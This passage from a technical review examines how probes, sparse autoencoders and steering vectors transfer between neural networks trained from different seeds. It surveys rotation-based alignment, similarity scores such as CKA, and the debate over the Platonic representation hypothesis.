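r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₘ))),

where a₁ to aₘ are the anchors. In the two-unit example, an input with centred activations (1, 1) in the reference has (−0.2, 1.4) in the source. Its cosines with anchors 1 and 3 are 0.71 and 0.71 in both. A probe trained on the cosines from one instance can therefore read those from another.

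The method assumes that retraining preserves the angles between activations. Rotations, reflections and overall rescaling preserve them, but a shift of the mean does not, so the activations have to be centred. Moschella and colleagues tested the assumption on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. For about 20,000 words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. After they described each word by its similarity to 300 random anchor words, the average was 0.86.

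Single anchors can be noisy. In a toy layer with 512 units, the inner product of two activations with y = 1 contains a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, reduce such noise by using weighted averages of many inputs as anchors. They also replace the cosine with

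(h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the instance's mean activation and C is its covariance matrix. In its exact form, this measure stays the same under any invertible linear map and any shift. They trained classifiers of product reviews on encoders for other languages and applied them to a French encoder. With random anchors and cosines, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 67 to 69. With both changes it was about 92, close to the 94 of a classifier trained on the French encoder itself.

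### Why distances alone may not be enough

All these methods require knowing which activation in one instance corresponds to which in the other. Unsupervised alignment is meant to work without this information. It compares the distances between inputs within each instance and searches for the pairing that makes the two sets of distances agree best.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, show how matching by distances can fail, using nine colours equally spaced around a colour wheel. Moving every colour one place round the wheel leaves all the distances the same, so a pairing that is wrong about every colour fits as well as the right one. Eighteen pairings fit equally well, including the right one. Nine are rotations and nine are reflections. In general, if a relabelling σ leaves all distances in one instance unchanged, combining σ with any pairing leaves that pairing's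 fit unchanged.

More computation barely helps. When Xu and Kanan raised the number of search restarts from 5 to 320, the average error on a simulated ring fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points and the same noise, the search found the right pairing every time. Adding colours on the same ring does not help either, as the tie remained exact from 6 colours to 72. Varying saturation and brightness as well as hue breaks the tie.

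The choice of colours still matters in real networks, even though they do not reproduce the colour wheel exactly. Xu and Kanan took 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models, split the units of each set into two halves and matched the colours between the halves. With the nine equally spaced hues, 75 percent of the pairings were badly wrong, compared with 2 percent for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

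The toy networks have the same problem. If y is distributed symmetrically around zero, replacing y with −y leaves the geometry of the activations unchanged, so no method based on distances can distinguish u from −u. One anchor with a clearly positive y resolves the sign, because it pairs a particular point in one instance with a particular point in the other. Paired anchors also have a limit, which Xu and Kanan describe but did not test. If two features respond identically to every input of a certain kind, adding more inputs of that kind cannot distinguish them.

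### Reading the four scores

Fitting probes before and after alignment gives an experimenter four scores to compare. For the fourth, the experimenter may use a held-out network's activations on the anchors to align it, but must not use its labels.

| Per-instance probes | Pooled probe, training instances | Pooled probe, held-out instances | Pooled probe after alignment, held-out instances | Likely explanation |
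|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The instances already share a direction |
| High | Low, or high with few instances in a wide layer | Near or below 0 | High | Mismatched coordinates |
| High | Low, or high with few instances in a wide layer | Near or below 0 | Low | More than a rotation separates the instances, or the anchors are inadequate |
| Low, but high with a nonlinear probe | Low | Near or below 0 | Low, but high with a nonlinear probe | Nonlinear encoding |
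| Low, but rising with more labelled inputs | Low | Near or below 0 | Higher than the per-instance score | Too little data |
| Near 0 with every probe and any amount of data | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Absent quantity, or one that none of the probes can extract |

As an example of nonlinear encoding, suppose a layer stores two independent signs, each 1 or −1, on separate units, and the quantity of interest is their product. Every linear probe has an R² of 0, and rotating the activations doesn't change that. A probe that can multiply two readings recovers the quantity, and after alignment the same probe works on every instance.

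When labelled inputs are scarce, a probe pooled across aligned instances can score higher than the per-instance probes. Suppose each toy instance has 512 units and only 600 labelled inputs. A least-squares probe on one instance then has almost as many weights as examples, and scores about 0.37 on new inputs. Ten accurately aligned instances provide 6,000 examples for the same number of weights, and the pooled probe scores about 0.90. The anchors need no labels, so there can be far more of them than labelled inputs.

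If per-instance probes do well but the aligned probe fails, the experimenter should try more anchors and then a less restricted map before concluding that the instances differ in substance. In the middle layers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, rotations alone would have understated how well the instances could be aligned. The table is of little use when the quantity has only one value per network, because then there are no per-instance scores.

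### Controls

The anchors must be separate from the test inputs. Saha and colleagues, for example, fitted their rotations on 45,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others. Even a preparatory step can leak information. When Gabriel and colleagues computed the principal components from all their texts, including the test texts, accuracy rose by 0.007 to 0.019.

But the anchors also have to resemble the test inputs. Achara and colleagues replaced photographs with edge drawings when aligning two image networks. A probe carried from one network to the other was right on ordinary photographs 72 percent of the time when half of the alignment images were replaced, but only 3.5 percent when all of them were. A low score after alignment may therefore reflect the choice of anchors.

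Shuffling the pairings tests whether alignment depends on matching the right inputs. The experimenter puts one instance's anchor rows in random order, refits the map and scores the probe again. In the orthogonal toy example with 512 units, the refitted map is essentially a random rotation, so the pooled probe does about as badly as with no alignment. The experimenter has to compute the shuffled score because it is not always near zero. Gabriel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between models in how they arranged eight categories of text. With the category labels shuffled, the correlation still averaged 0.63, because any two groupings of the texts shared simple properties such as word length.

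Aligning untrained networks with the same anchors and fitting the same pooled probe shows how much agreement comes from the inputs and the architecture. In a related comparison, Saha and colleagues scored each image by how closely the aligned networks agreed on it. The scores from randomly initialised networks were largely uncorrelated with those from trained ones.

After alignment, a probe can also succeed by detecting a different quantity from the one intended. In the common space of Gabriel and colleagues, questions that were nearest neighbours had the same outcome 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, where the outcome was whether the language model Pythia answered correctly. The type of question could explain this, because Pythia had answered none of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones. Among factual questions alone, the figure was 83 percent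 against 77 by chance. With so few questions, that difference is too small to count as evidence that a question's position predicts whether Pythia will answer it correctly.

### How a map can manufacture agreement

The most serious error is to use the labels when fitting the map. Suppose each instance k gets its own linear map Tₖ, chosen so that a shared probe w predicts y as well as possible. The prediction w · (Tₖh) equals (Tₖᵀw) · h, so it is the output of a per-instance probe with weights Tₖᵀw. The shared probe can be any direction, and the pooled score will match the per-instance scores even if the instances have nothing else in common.

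Restricting the map to rotations does not solve this, because for any two directions, some rotation carries one to the other. Even a map that only reorders the units can nearly align them. If we take two random directions in 512 dimensions and reorder the units of one so that its weights rank in the same order as the other's, the cosine between them rises from about 0 to about 0.99.

Labels can also enter the alignment through the pairing. If the experimenter pairs one network's response to any cat picture with another network's response to any cat picture, the map is fitted to match categories across the networks, which will help a probe for those categories.

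A flexible map can overfit even without labels. When the units outnumber the anchors, an unrestricted linear map can usually send the anchors' activations in one instance exactly to those in another, even if the pairings are shuffled. The failure shows only on new inputs. If labels were used to fit the map, the experimenter can still test it on a quantity that was not. A rotation chosen to match one direction doesn't determine how the others are matched, so there is no reason to expect it to carry over a probe for an unrelated quantity unless the instances share more of their geometry.

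## Image networks from different seeds: matching units, matching subspaces and similarity scores

The toy networks differ by a reordering, a sign flip or a rotation because we built them that way. How trained networks differ has to be measured, and much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on the photographs of ImageNet. The networks were based on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were between 58.65 and 58.84 percent, so any internal differences were not visible in their performance.

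### Matching units one to one

Li and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation images through all four networks and correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. A unit is a filter that the layer applies at every position in the image. They matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart in one analysis, allowing several units to share a match, and matched units one-to-one in the other.

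In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17 percent in the first layer, 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth. Matching units by mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear dependence, gave much the same pairings.

Forcing every unit to have its own partner often produced much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit. Reordering the units would not have made the columns of a pooled table comparable, because activation levels differed too. According to the supplement to *Convergent Learning*, the highest average activation of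 any unit in one layer ranged from 49 to 120 across the four networks.

### Shared subspaces, different basis vectors

A unit without a counterpart may respond to something that the other network never learned. It may also respond to something that the other network spreads over several units. Suppose a layer carries four independent features, each with variance 1, and network A gives each feature its own unit. Network B's units hold these combinations of the features:

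½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Every unit in A then has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every unit in B, so no unit has a close match in the other network. But half the sum of B's four units equals the first feature, and similar sums give the other three. The networks share a four-dimensional subspace but have different basis vectors, which are the directions that individual units represent.

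A probe for the first feature needs the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) in A and (½, ½, ½, ½) in B. Reordering B's units does not change the four equal weights, so unit matching cannot repair a pooled probe in this case, although a rotation can.

To look for such combinations, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict one network's units from the other's, with a penalty that pushes most of the map's weights to zero. In the first layer, the error was 0.170 without the penalty and 0.172 with a penalty that left most weights at zero. A heavier penalty reduced the map to an average of 4.7 of the 96 units for each prediction and raised the error to 0.235. The heaviest penalties gave errors of about 0.5. In the second layer, a map that used an average of 2.5 of the 256 units had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty.

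The third to fifth layers had errors of 0.43 to 0.48 even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed. Their evidence that networks share subspaces therefore comes mainly from the first two layers. They also clustered the units of two networks together by correlation, which allows a cluster to contain different numbers of units from each network. One cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects.

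### Are individual units special?

If only the subspace matters, a single unit should be no more meaningful than any other direction in the layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, using images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. The unit counted as a detector for a concept if these regions overlapped enough with the regions labelled as that concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

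They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations reduced it less. If every direction had been equally meaningful, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the top layers from scratch, once on the original activations and once on the rotated ones. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. The top layers could use either set of coordinates, so the task does not require interpretable units. The fixed nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately, may favour them.

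Because training favours certain axes, two seeds are less likely to differ by an arbitrary rotation, but their axes can still be in a different order. Zhou and colleagues retrained the network from three more random starts and found similar numbers of detectors each time. Those counts don't show whether the detector for lamps, for example, had the same position in the layer each time, which a pooled probe needs.

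### Linear maps, rotations and reorderings compared

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) extended Li and colleagues' comparison, which had used one architecture and one dataset. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds for four architectures (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19), on both ImageNet and the smaller dataset CIFAR100. For each layer they fitted three kinds of map from one network to the other: an unrestricted linear map, a rotation or reflection found by Procrustes, and a reordering of the units. They scored each map by the correlation between the mapped activations and the other network's actual activations on images left out of the fit.

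Linear maps scored highest, but rotations scored nearly as high, which suggests that most of the difference between networks trained from two seeds is a rotation or reflection. Agreement was strongest in the first layers and fell with depth, though Kapoor and colleagues still found it to be above 0.5 in the deeper layers. They used different networks from the 2015 study, so their result doesn't establish what went wrong in that study's upper layers, but it makes a failed fit a more plausible explanation.

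Reorderings scored lower than rotations. Kapoor and colleagues rotated one network's activations at random and matched the units again to test whether the reorderings captured a real correspondence between units. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the layers of the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Original units | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
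| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The original score was higher than the rotated score in every layer of these four networks, by 10 to 202 percent in ResNet18, depending on the layer. So individual units match to some extent across seeds, consistent with the result of Zhou and colleagues. But the rotated scores are far from zero, so a matching score of 0.5 does not by itself show that units correspond. On CIFAR100 the difference was smaller, and in at least one layer of ResNet50 the rotated score was slightly higher.

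By contrast, vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had statistically the same unit-matching scores with and without the rotation. This fits the earlier account of symmetries, because the activations came from the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity ties features to particular units. A good part of the mismatch between convolutional networks trained from different seeds may therefore come from reordered units, whereas transformers should differ by a general rotation.

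Kapoor and colleagues also followed rotation scores through the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Nearly all of the eventual agreement appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. In the earliest layers, training barely changed the score and sometimes lowered it, because even an untrained early layer is close to a linear map of the image. They conclude that the agreement comes mostly from the images and the architecture, and little from the networks' final solution to the task. They did not measure when the agreement arises within the first epoch, and they note that their scores may miss small changes that matter for the task.

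Finally, they tested the ImageNet networks on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, and rotated or noisy pictures. The networks' early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but their late layers agreed less, and least on the sets the networks classified worst. Researchers would usually look for object categories in late layers, so a probe aligned on photographs may do poorly there on unusual images, even if each network still encodes the category.

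### Two scores that do not depend on coordinates

Many comparisons of networks skip the map and report a similarity score. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same N inputs, with one row per input and the mean of every column subtracted. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from two N × N tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the inner product of the first network's activations for inputs i and j. The score is the cosine between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

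CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Rotating Y by an orthogonal matrix Q does not change CKA, because (YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ. Multiplying all of Y by one number does not change it either, because this scales L as a whole and the factor cancels in the fraction. Karasan lists both of these invariances. Because the column means are subtracted, adding a constant to any column of Y also leaves CKA unchanged.

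Canonical correlation analysis, introduced above as a way to align networks, also yields a score. The first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb),

where the maximum is over all directions a and b. The simplest score averages the correlations of all n pairs of directions. It stays the same under any invertible linear map M, because (YM)(M⁻¹b) = Yb.

| Change to one network's activations | Unit matching by correlation | CKA | Mean canonical correlation |
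|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | Same | Same | Same |
| One positive factor for all units | Same | Same | Same |
| A different positive factor for each unit | Same | Changes | Same |
| Reordering of the units | Same | Same | Same |
| General rotation or reflection | Changes | Same | Same |
| Other invertible linear maps | Changes | Changes | Same |

These scores predict little about a pooled probe, as an example with four inputs and two units shows. Network A produces the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the quantity y is the first coordinate. Network B produces the same activations with all signs reversed. The minus signs cancel in every inner product, so K = L and CKA is 1. Both canonical correlations are also 1, since projecting A onto (1, 0) and B onto (−1, 0) gives identical values, as does projecting them onto (0, 1) and (0, −1).

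But A and B encode y along opposite directions, which cancel in a pooled fit, as u and −u did for the toy instances. The best pooled probe always predicts zero and has an R² of 0, while a separate probe on either network has an R² of 1.

A pooled probe can also work when CKA is low. Suppose network C has the same first unit as A, but its second unit is four times as large. CKA between A and C is 128/272, or 0.47, yet the probe w = (1, 0) recovers y perfectly in both. We therefore can't tell from a high or low CKA score alone whether a pooled probe will work.

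### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Scores of this kind are central to a dispute about whether all large models end up with the same representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between their representations of the same items become more similar.

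The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item i, let Aᵢ be its k nearest neighbours among the pictures and Bᵢ its k nearest neighbours among the captions. The score is the average overlap,

(1/N) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k,

with k = 10. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. The overlap was small in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, where chance is about 0.01.

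Most of the dispute is about measurement, but one objection is philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but argues that their representations cannot converge to the "model of reality" in the Platonic claim, because that model is not itself a representation.

### Chance similarity and calibration

Unrelated networks do not score zero on CKA. If one shuffles which input goes with which, the average score is

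√(PR_A · PR_B) / (N − 1),

where PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions over which a network's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs and 300 such directions in each network, chance alone gives 0.29. Larger models tend to be wider, which can raise this baseline. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. More comparisons mean a higher maximum, even when there is nothing to find.

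Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects. They shuffle the inputs many times, take the maximum score over layers each time, and find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of these maxima exceed. An observed score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a score based on Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but after calibration the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs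 are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

### Replies to the calibration argument

Koepke and colleagues question even the agreement about nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest make up 1 percent of the collection, and some are only loosely related to the query because nothing closer is available. When they searched 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady only when the number of neighbours, k, was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size. Pairs of models that both processed images, or both processed text, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In their view, image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

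The trend with capability also weakened. Koepke and colleagues used the straight lines fitted to the models in the 2024 study to predict the alignment of newer language models. On four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, worse than guessing the newer models' mean alignment. On two measures of language prediction from the original study, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued there.

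*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identities of the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The paper adds a global score that uses only identities. This score counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. The overlap generally grew with model size after calibration. When the lengths of the shared links also had to agree, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees.

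Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the tree adds little. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared. They also dispute the calibration result. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the layer with the highest chance score, and that chance score can rise faster with model size than the real score does. Across three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance and kept the original preprocessing, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the raw one in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

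Their results also cast doubt on the neighbour trend. In the BLOOMZ family at middle depth, the trend in neighbour overlap was 0.84 with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing and −0.92 with a simpler normalisation. A trend that changes sign with the preprocessing is weak support for any version of the hypothesis. The evidence that image and text models agree on coarse categories is much stronger than the evidence that they agree more as they get larger.

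### Why shared geometry does not rescue a pooled probe

Even if the strongest version of the hypothesis were true and all networks had exactly the same distances between inputs, each network's activations could still be a rotated copy of every other's. CKA, neighbour overlap and spanning trees would all show perfect agreement, because rotation preserves distances and inner products. But if the rotations are random and the layers wide, the directions that encode y in different networks are nearly orthogonal, and a pooled probe fails on a new network as it did in the toy example.

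Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which is simple enough to show which parts of its representation are fixed by training. It compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible V, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but the distances between compressed inputs depend on VᵀV. Under ordinary gradient descent, V depends on the starting weights. None of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size tested, and none of 500 pairs did in the infinite-data limit.

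Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed this by giving all the best solutions for a dataset the same VᵀV. With 4,096 or more training examples, the runs reliably agreed on CKA, distances and neighbours. But weight decay does not fix the rotation, because (QV)ᵀ(QV) = VᵀV for any orthogonal Q, and rotating the weights does not change the penalty either. Training can therefore give every run the same geometry while the direction of y varies randomly between runs.

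Shared geometry does make the probe's failure easier to repair, because a rotation estimated from anchor inputs is then enough. How well the rotation works depends on which parts of the geometry agree. Koepke and colleagues compared the rankings of all pairwise distances in vision and language models on ImageNet pictures with long captions. The rank correlation was 0.75 when they used only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. After alignment, a probe for a broad category that lies along those three directions should therefore transfer better than a probe for differences within a category.

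## Language models trained from different seeds

Probes fitted separately to each language model give much the same results from seed to seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the seed by training five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. With the original runs, this gave ten instances of every size. All of them learned from the same English text with the same settings. The seed determined the starting weights and how documents filled the training batches.

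Van der Wal and colleagues fitted new linear probes to each model instance for seven tasks: parts of speech, syntactic dependencies, named entities, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Each probe read a weighted sum of all the layers' activations. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then mostly held steady except in the smallest models. They show the spread across seeds only as a shaded band around each average curve, and conclude that the representations "remain similar across seeds".

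"Similar" here means that probes work about equally well on each network. The study also compared the directions that the probes use, but only between successive checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run, where the angle between directions fell to about 20 degrees by the end. It did not compare the sentiment directions of different seeds.

The instances also answer some questions differently. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between each seed and the original run settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the ten instances with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training error and ended as outliers in accuracy.

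### Moving an autoencoder between seeds

McCann's comparison of nine Pythia-70m instances from the *PolyPythias* release tests the directions themselves. In place of a probe, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), ĥ = Df + b.

The encoder E turns the activations h into feature strengths f, and a penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The decoder D holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to produce ĥ, a copy of h. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Each row of E is in effect a linear probe with a threshold. The autoencoder has eight features for each of the 512 coordinates, so training it on one seed yields 4,096 probes that one can apply to another seed all at once.

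McCann applied the autoencoders trained on seed 1 to the other eight seeds at seven points in the residual stream and measured explained variance, which is R² for the reconstructed activations. Average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across these points, and was negative at every point from the output of the third block onwards. Fitting one Procrustes rotation for each seed and point raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. After rotation, it was highest in the middle layers and lowest before the first block.

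The same thing happened in a much smaller transformer, with two layers and about 104,000 parameters, that tracks the nesting of brackets. Across five independently trained copies, explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 before rotation and between 0.965 and 0.987 after it. For another group of five, McCann copied the trained input and output weights of one network into the other four and froze them. Explained variance was still negative at every internal point, and rotation raised it to between 0.976 and 0.990.

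### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

McCann also gave the small transformer's autoencoders random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Explained variance was between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann's point is that the autoencoders reconstruct even noise better than a sibling network's activations. But the result also means that an autoencoder can reconstruct almost any vectors with the right covariance, whether or not the features are present. A rotation could therefore restore most of the explained variance just by matching the covariance of two seeds.

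Shuffling the pairings before fitting the rotation would show how much of the recovery comes from this. In the toy networks, shuffling gave an essentially random rotation, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Even with random pairings, Procrustes would tend to map the highest-variance directions of one seed to those of the other, with arbitrary signs. McCann does not report the explained variance after shuffling, which is the right baseline for the 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia.

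In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the rotation account would be false if rotation failed to improve explained variance for a pair of large models. For the reason just given, that test is easy to pass.

### Do individual features match?

A harder test is whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both networks. McCann ran the same text through two seeds, applied the same autoencoder to both, and correlated each feature's strength in one seed with its strength in the other. On Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the point in the network. The share of features correlated above 0.5 rose from at most 8 percent to between 15 and 51 percent. In the small transformer, the average correlation rose from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74.

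Matching the covariance alone could not produce this gain, because it doesn't link tokens in one seed to the same tokens in the other. So the seeds share features, and the rotation finds part of the correspondence. But with a correlation of 0.44, a feature's strength in one seed accounts for only 19 percent of its variance in the other. Some of the shortfall may come from the encoder's threshold, which can set a rarely active feature to zero when its direction is slightly off. A probe for something common and strongly encoded might transfer better than the typical feature does.

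McCann describes the seeds as computing the same function in different coordinates. The small transformers do produce nearly the same outputs, but the Pythia seeds agree only moderately on individual answers, so we should not expect a rotation to match them exactly. Even the small transformers differ in more than their coordinates. McCann removed ten components, such as attention heads, one at a time and measured how much the error increased. Among the copies with shared input and output weights, the increases in one network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69 after the weights were aligned. The copies seem to distribute the computation differently among their components.

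### Is a rotation the right kind of map?

Researchers had asked what kind of map relates two seeds before the Pythia seeds were available. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, studied 25 copies of BERT, an older language model that reads a whole passage at once. They averaged each copy's activations over the tokens of a sentence and looked for an invertible map from one copy to another. Their preferred map was a neural network built from steps that one can undo exactly:

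y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁).

Each step leaves one part of the vector, x₁, unchanged and uses it to compute a scale s and a shift t for the other part, x₂. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

Ren and colleagues tested whether a map preserved what the networks use, working with copies fine-tuned on a classification task. They mapped the last layer's activations from one copy into another, then applied the second copy's classifier to the result. With the invertible network as the map, accuracy was 76, 74 and 86 percent on three tasks. With linear regression, it was 37, 54 and 46 percent, close to the 34, 50 and 53 percent for random labels.

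These numbers are evidence that BERT seeds differ by a nonlinear map only if the linear baseline is sound, and its training errors look odd. Least squares has the lowest training error of any linear map, yet on two of the three datasets its training error was higher than that of a variant of canonical correlation analysis, which is also linear (0.100 against 0.055 on one dataset). Either the regression was far from its optimum or the two errors are not on the same scale. Ren and colleagues did not try a rotation, so we don't know whether one would have worked. They did find that copies agreed better in the first six layers than in the last six, where the distance left after alignment rose from 0.03 to over 0.06.

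More recent evidence favours rotations, even for networks that differ in more than their seed. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared 36 pairs of separately trained monolingual models. It tested whether each text's nearest neighbour in the other model's activations was the matching text in the other language. This was true 0.2 percent of the time without a map and 88.7 percent of the time with one Procrustes rotation. Noise with the right covariance could not pass this test, because success depends on matching individual texts.

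A linear map with a shift had a smaller squared error than the rotation (0.439 compared with 0.689) but found fewer of the matching texts. The lower error could mean that the models stretch some directions relative to one another. It could also arise because the linear map shrinks noisy readings, which lowers the error even when the true relation is a rotation plus noise. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* attributes the rotation's advantage in matching texts to its preservation of angles.

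### Steering with unaligned vectors

If networks trained from different seeds use different coordinates, a direction taken from one should also be the wrong direction for changing the behaviour of another. A steering vector is a direction added to a network's activations to influence its output. McCann made three steering vectors from seed 1 of Pythia-70m, each by subtracting the average activations for one set of sentences from the average for another. One contrasted positive with negative sentences, another contrasted large with small numbers, and the third concerned which of two people a sentence refers to.

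When these vectors were added to other seeds without alignment, they changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in seed 1, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence has no sign, so it can't show that a vector moved the output in the opposite direction. A random rotation wouldn't be expected to cause a reversal either. In 512 dimensions, it would leave the vector almost orthogonal to the right direction, so the effect should be unrelated to the intended one. The effect may be larger because the network's activations normally vary little along an arbitrary direction, so a change of the same size disrupts the network more.

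In the small transformers with shared input and output weights, the result depended on the vector. One that shifted the network's count of nesting depth worked about equally well in all copies, with a ratio of 1.02. In other copies, a vector that suppressed the signal for an invalid sequence needed about four times the dose, and a third, for closing brackets, had 8.4 times the effect. McCann's explanation is that the shared output weights fix the direction for depth, while directions that only the internal layers use are free to rotate. This fits the first two vectors well.

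McCann writes in the abstract that a rotation also transfers steering vectors, but the reported experiments only use unrotated vectors. *Features of SAEs are universal* lists the benefit of rotating the vectors before applying them as a prediction.

### How random are the rotations?

McCann makes a stronger claim as well, that the rotation between two seeds is a uniformly random draw from all possible rotations, and asks readers of the post to scrutinise it more than any other. Part of the evidence is the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity matrix I, which would mean no rotation at all. For d coordinates,

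‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R).

A uniformly random rotation has a trace of 0, give or take about 1, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be close to √1024 = 32.00. The average over all seeds and points was 31.99.

However, the distance depends only on the trace, so many non-random rotations have the same distance. Suppose that one seed has the same units as another, but each has moved one place along, with the last unit moving to the front. The trace is 0 and the distance is exactly 32. This reordering would also pass McCann's second test, which compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle. McCann rules it out by measuring the distance from the fitted rotations to the nearest reordering of the units. That distance is 29.6, about what one would expect for a random matrix.

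The eigenvalue test gave a p-value of 1.000, but this result is not decisive because the test assumes that the eigenvalues are independent. Eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they spread out more evenly than independent numbers would. Two independent samples as large as McCann's would typically differ by about 0.013 on the test's scale, whereas the measured difference was 0.0027. The test will therefore hardly ever reject eigenvalues that are spread evenly around the circle.

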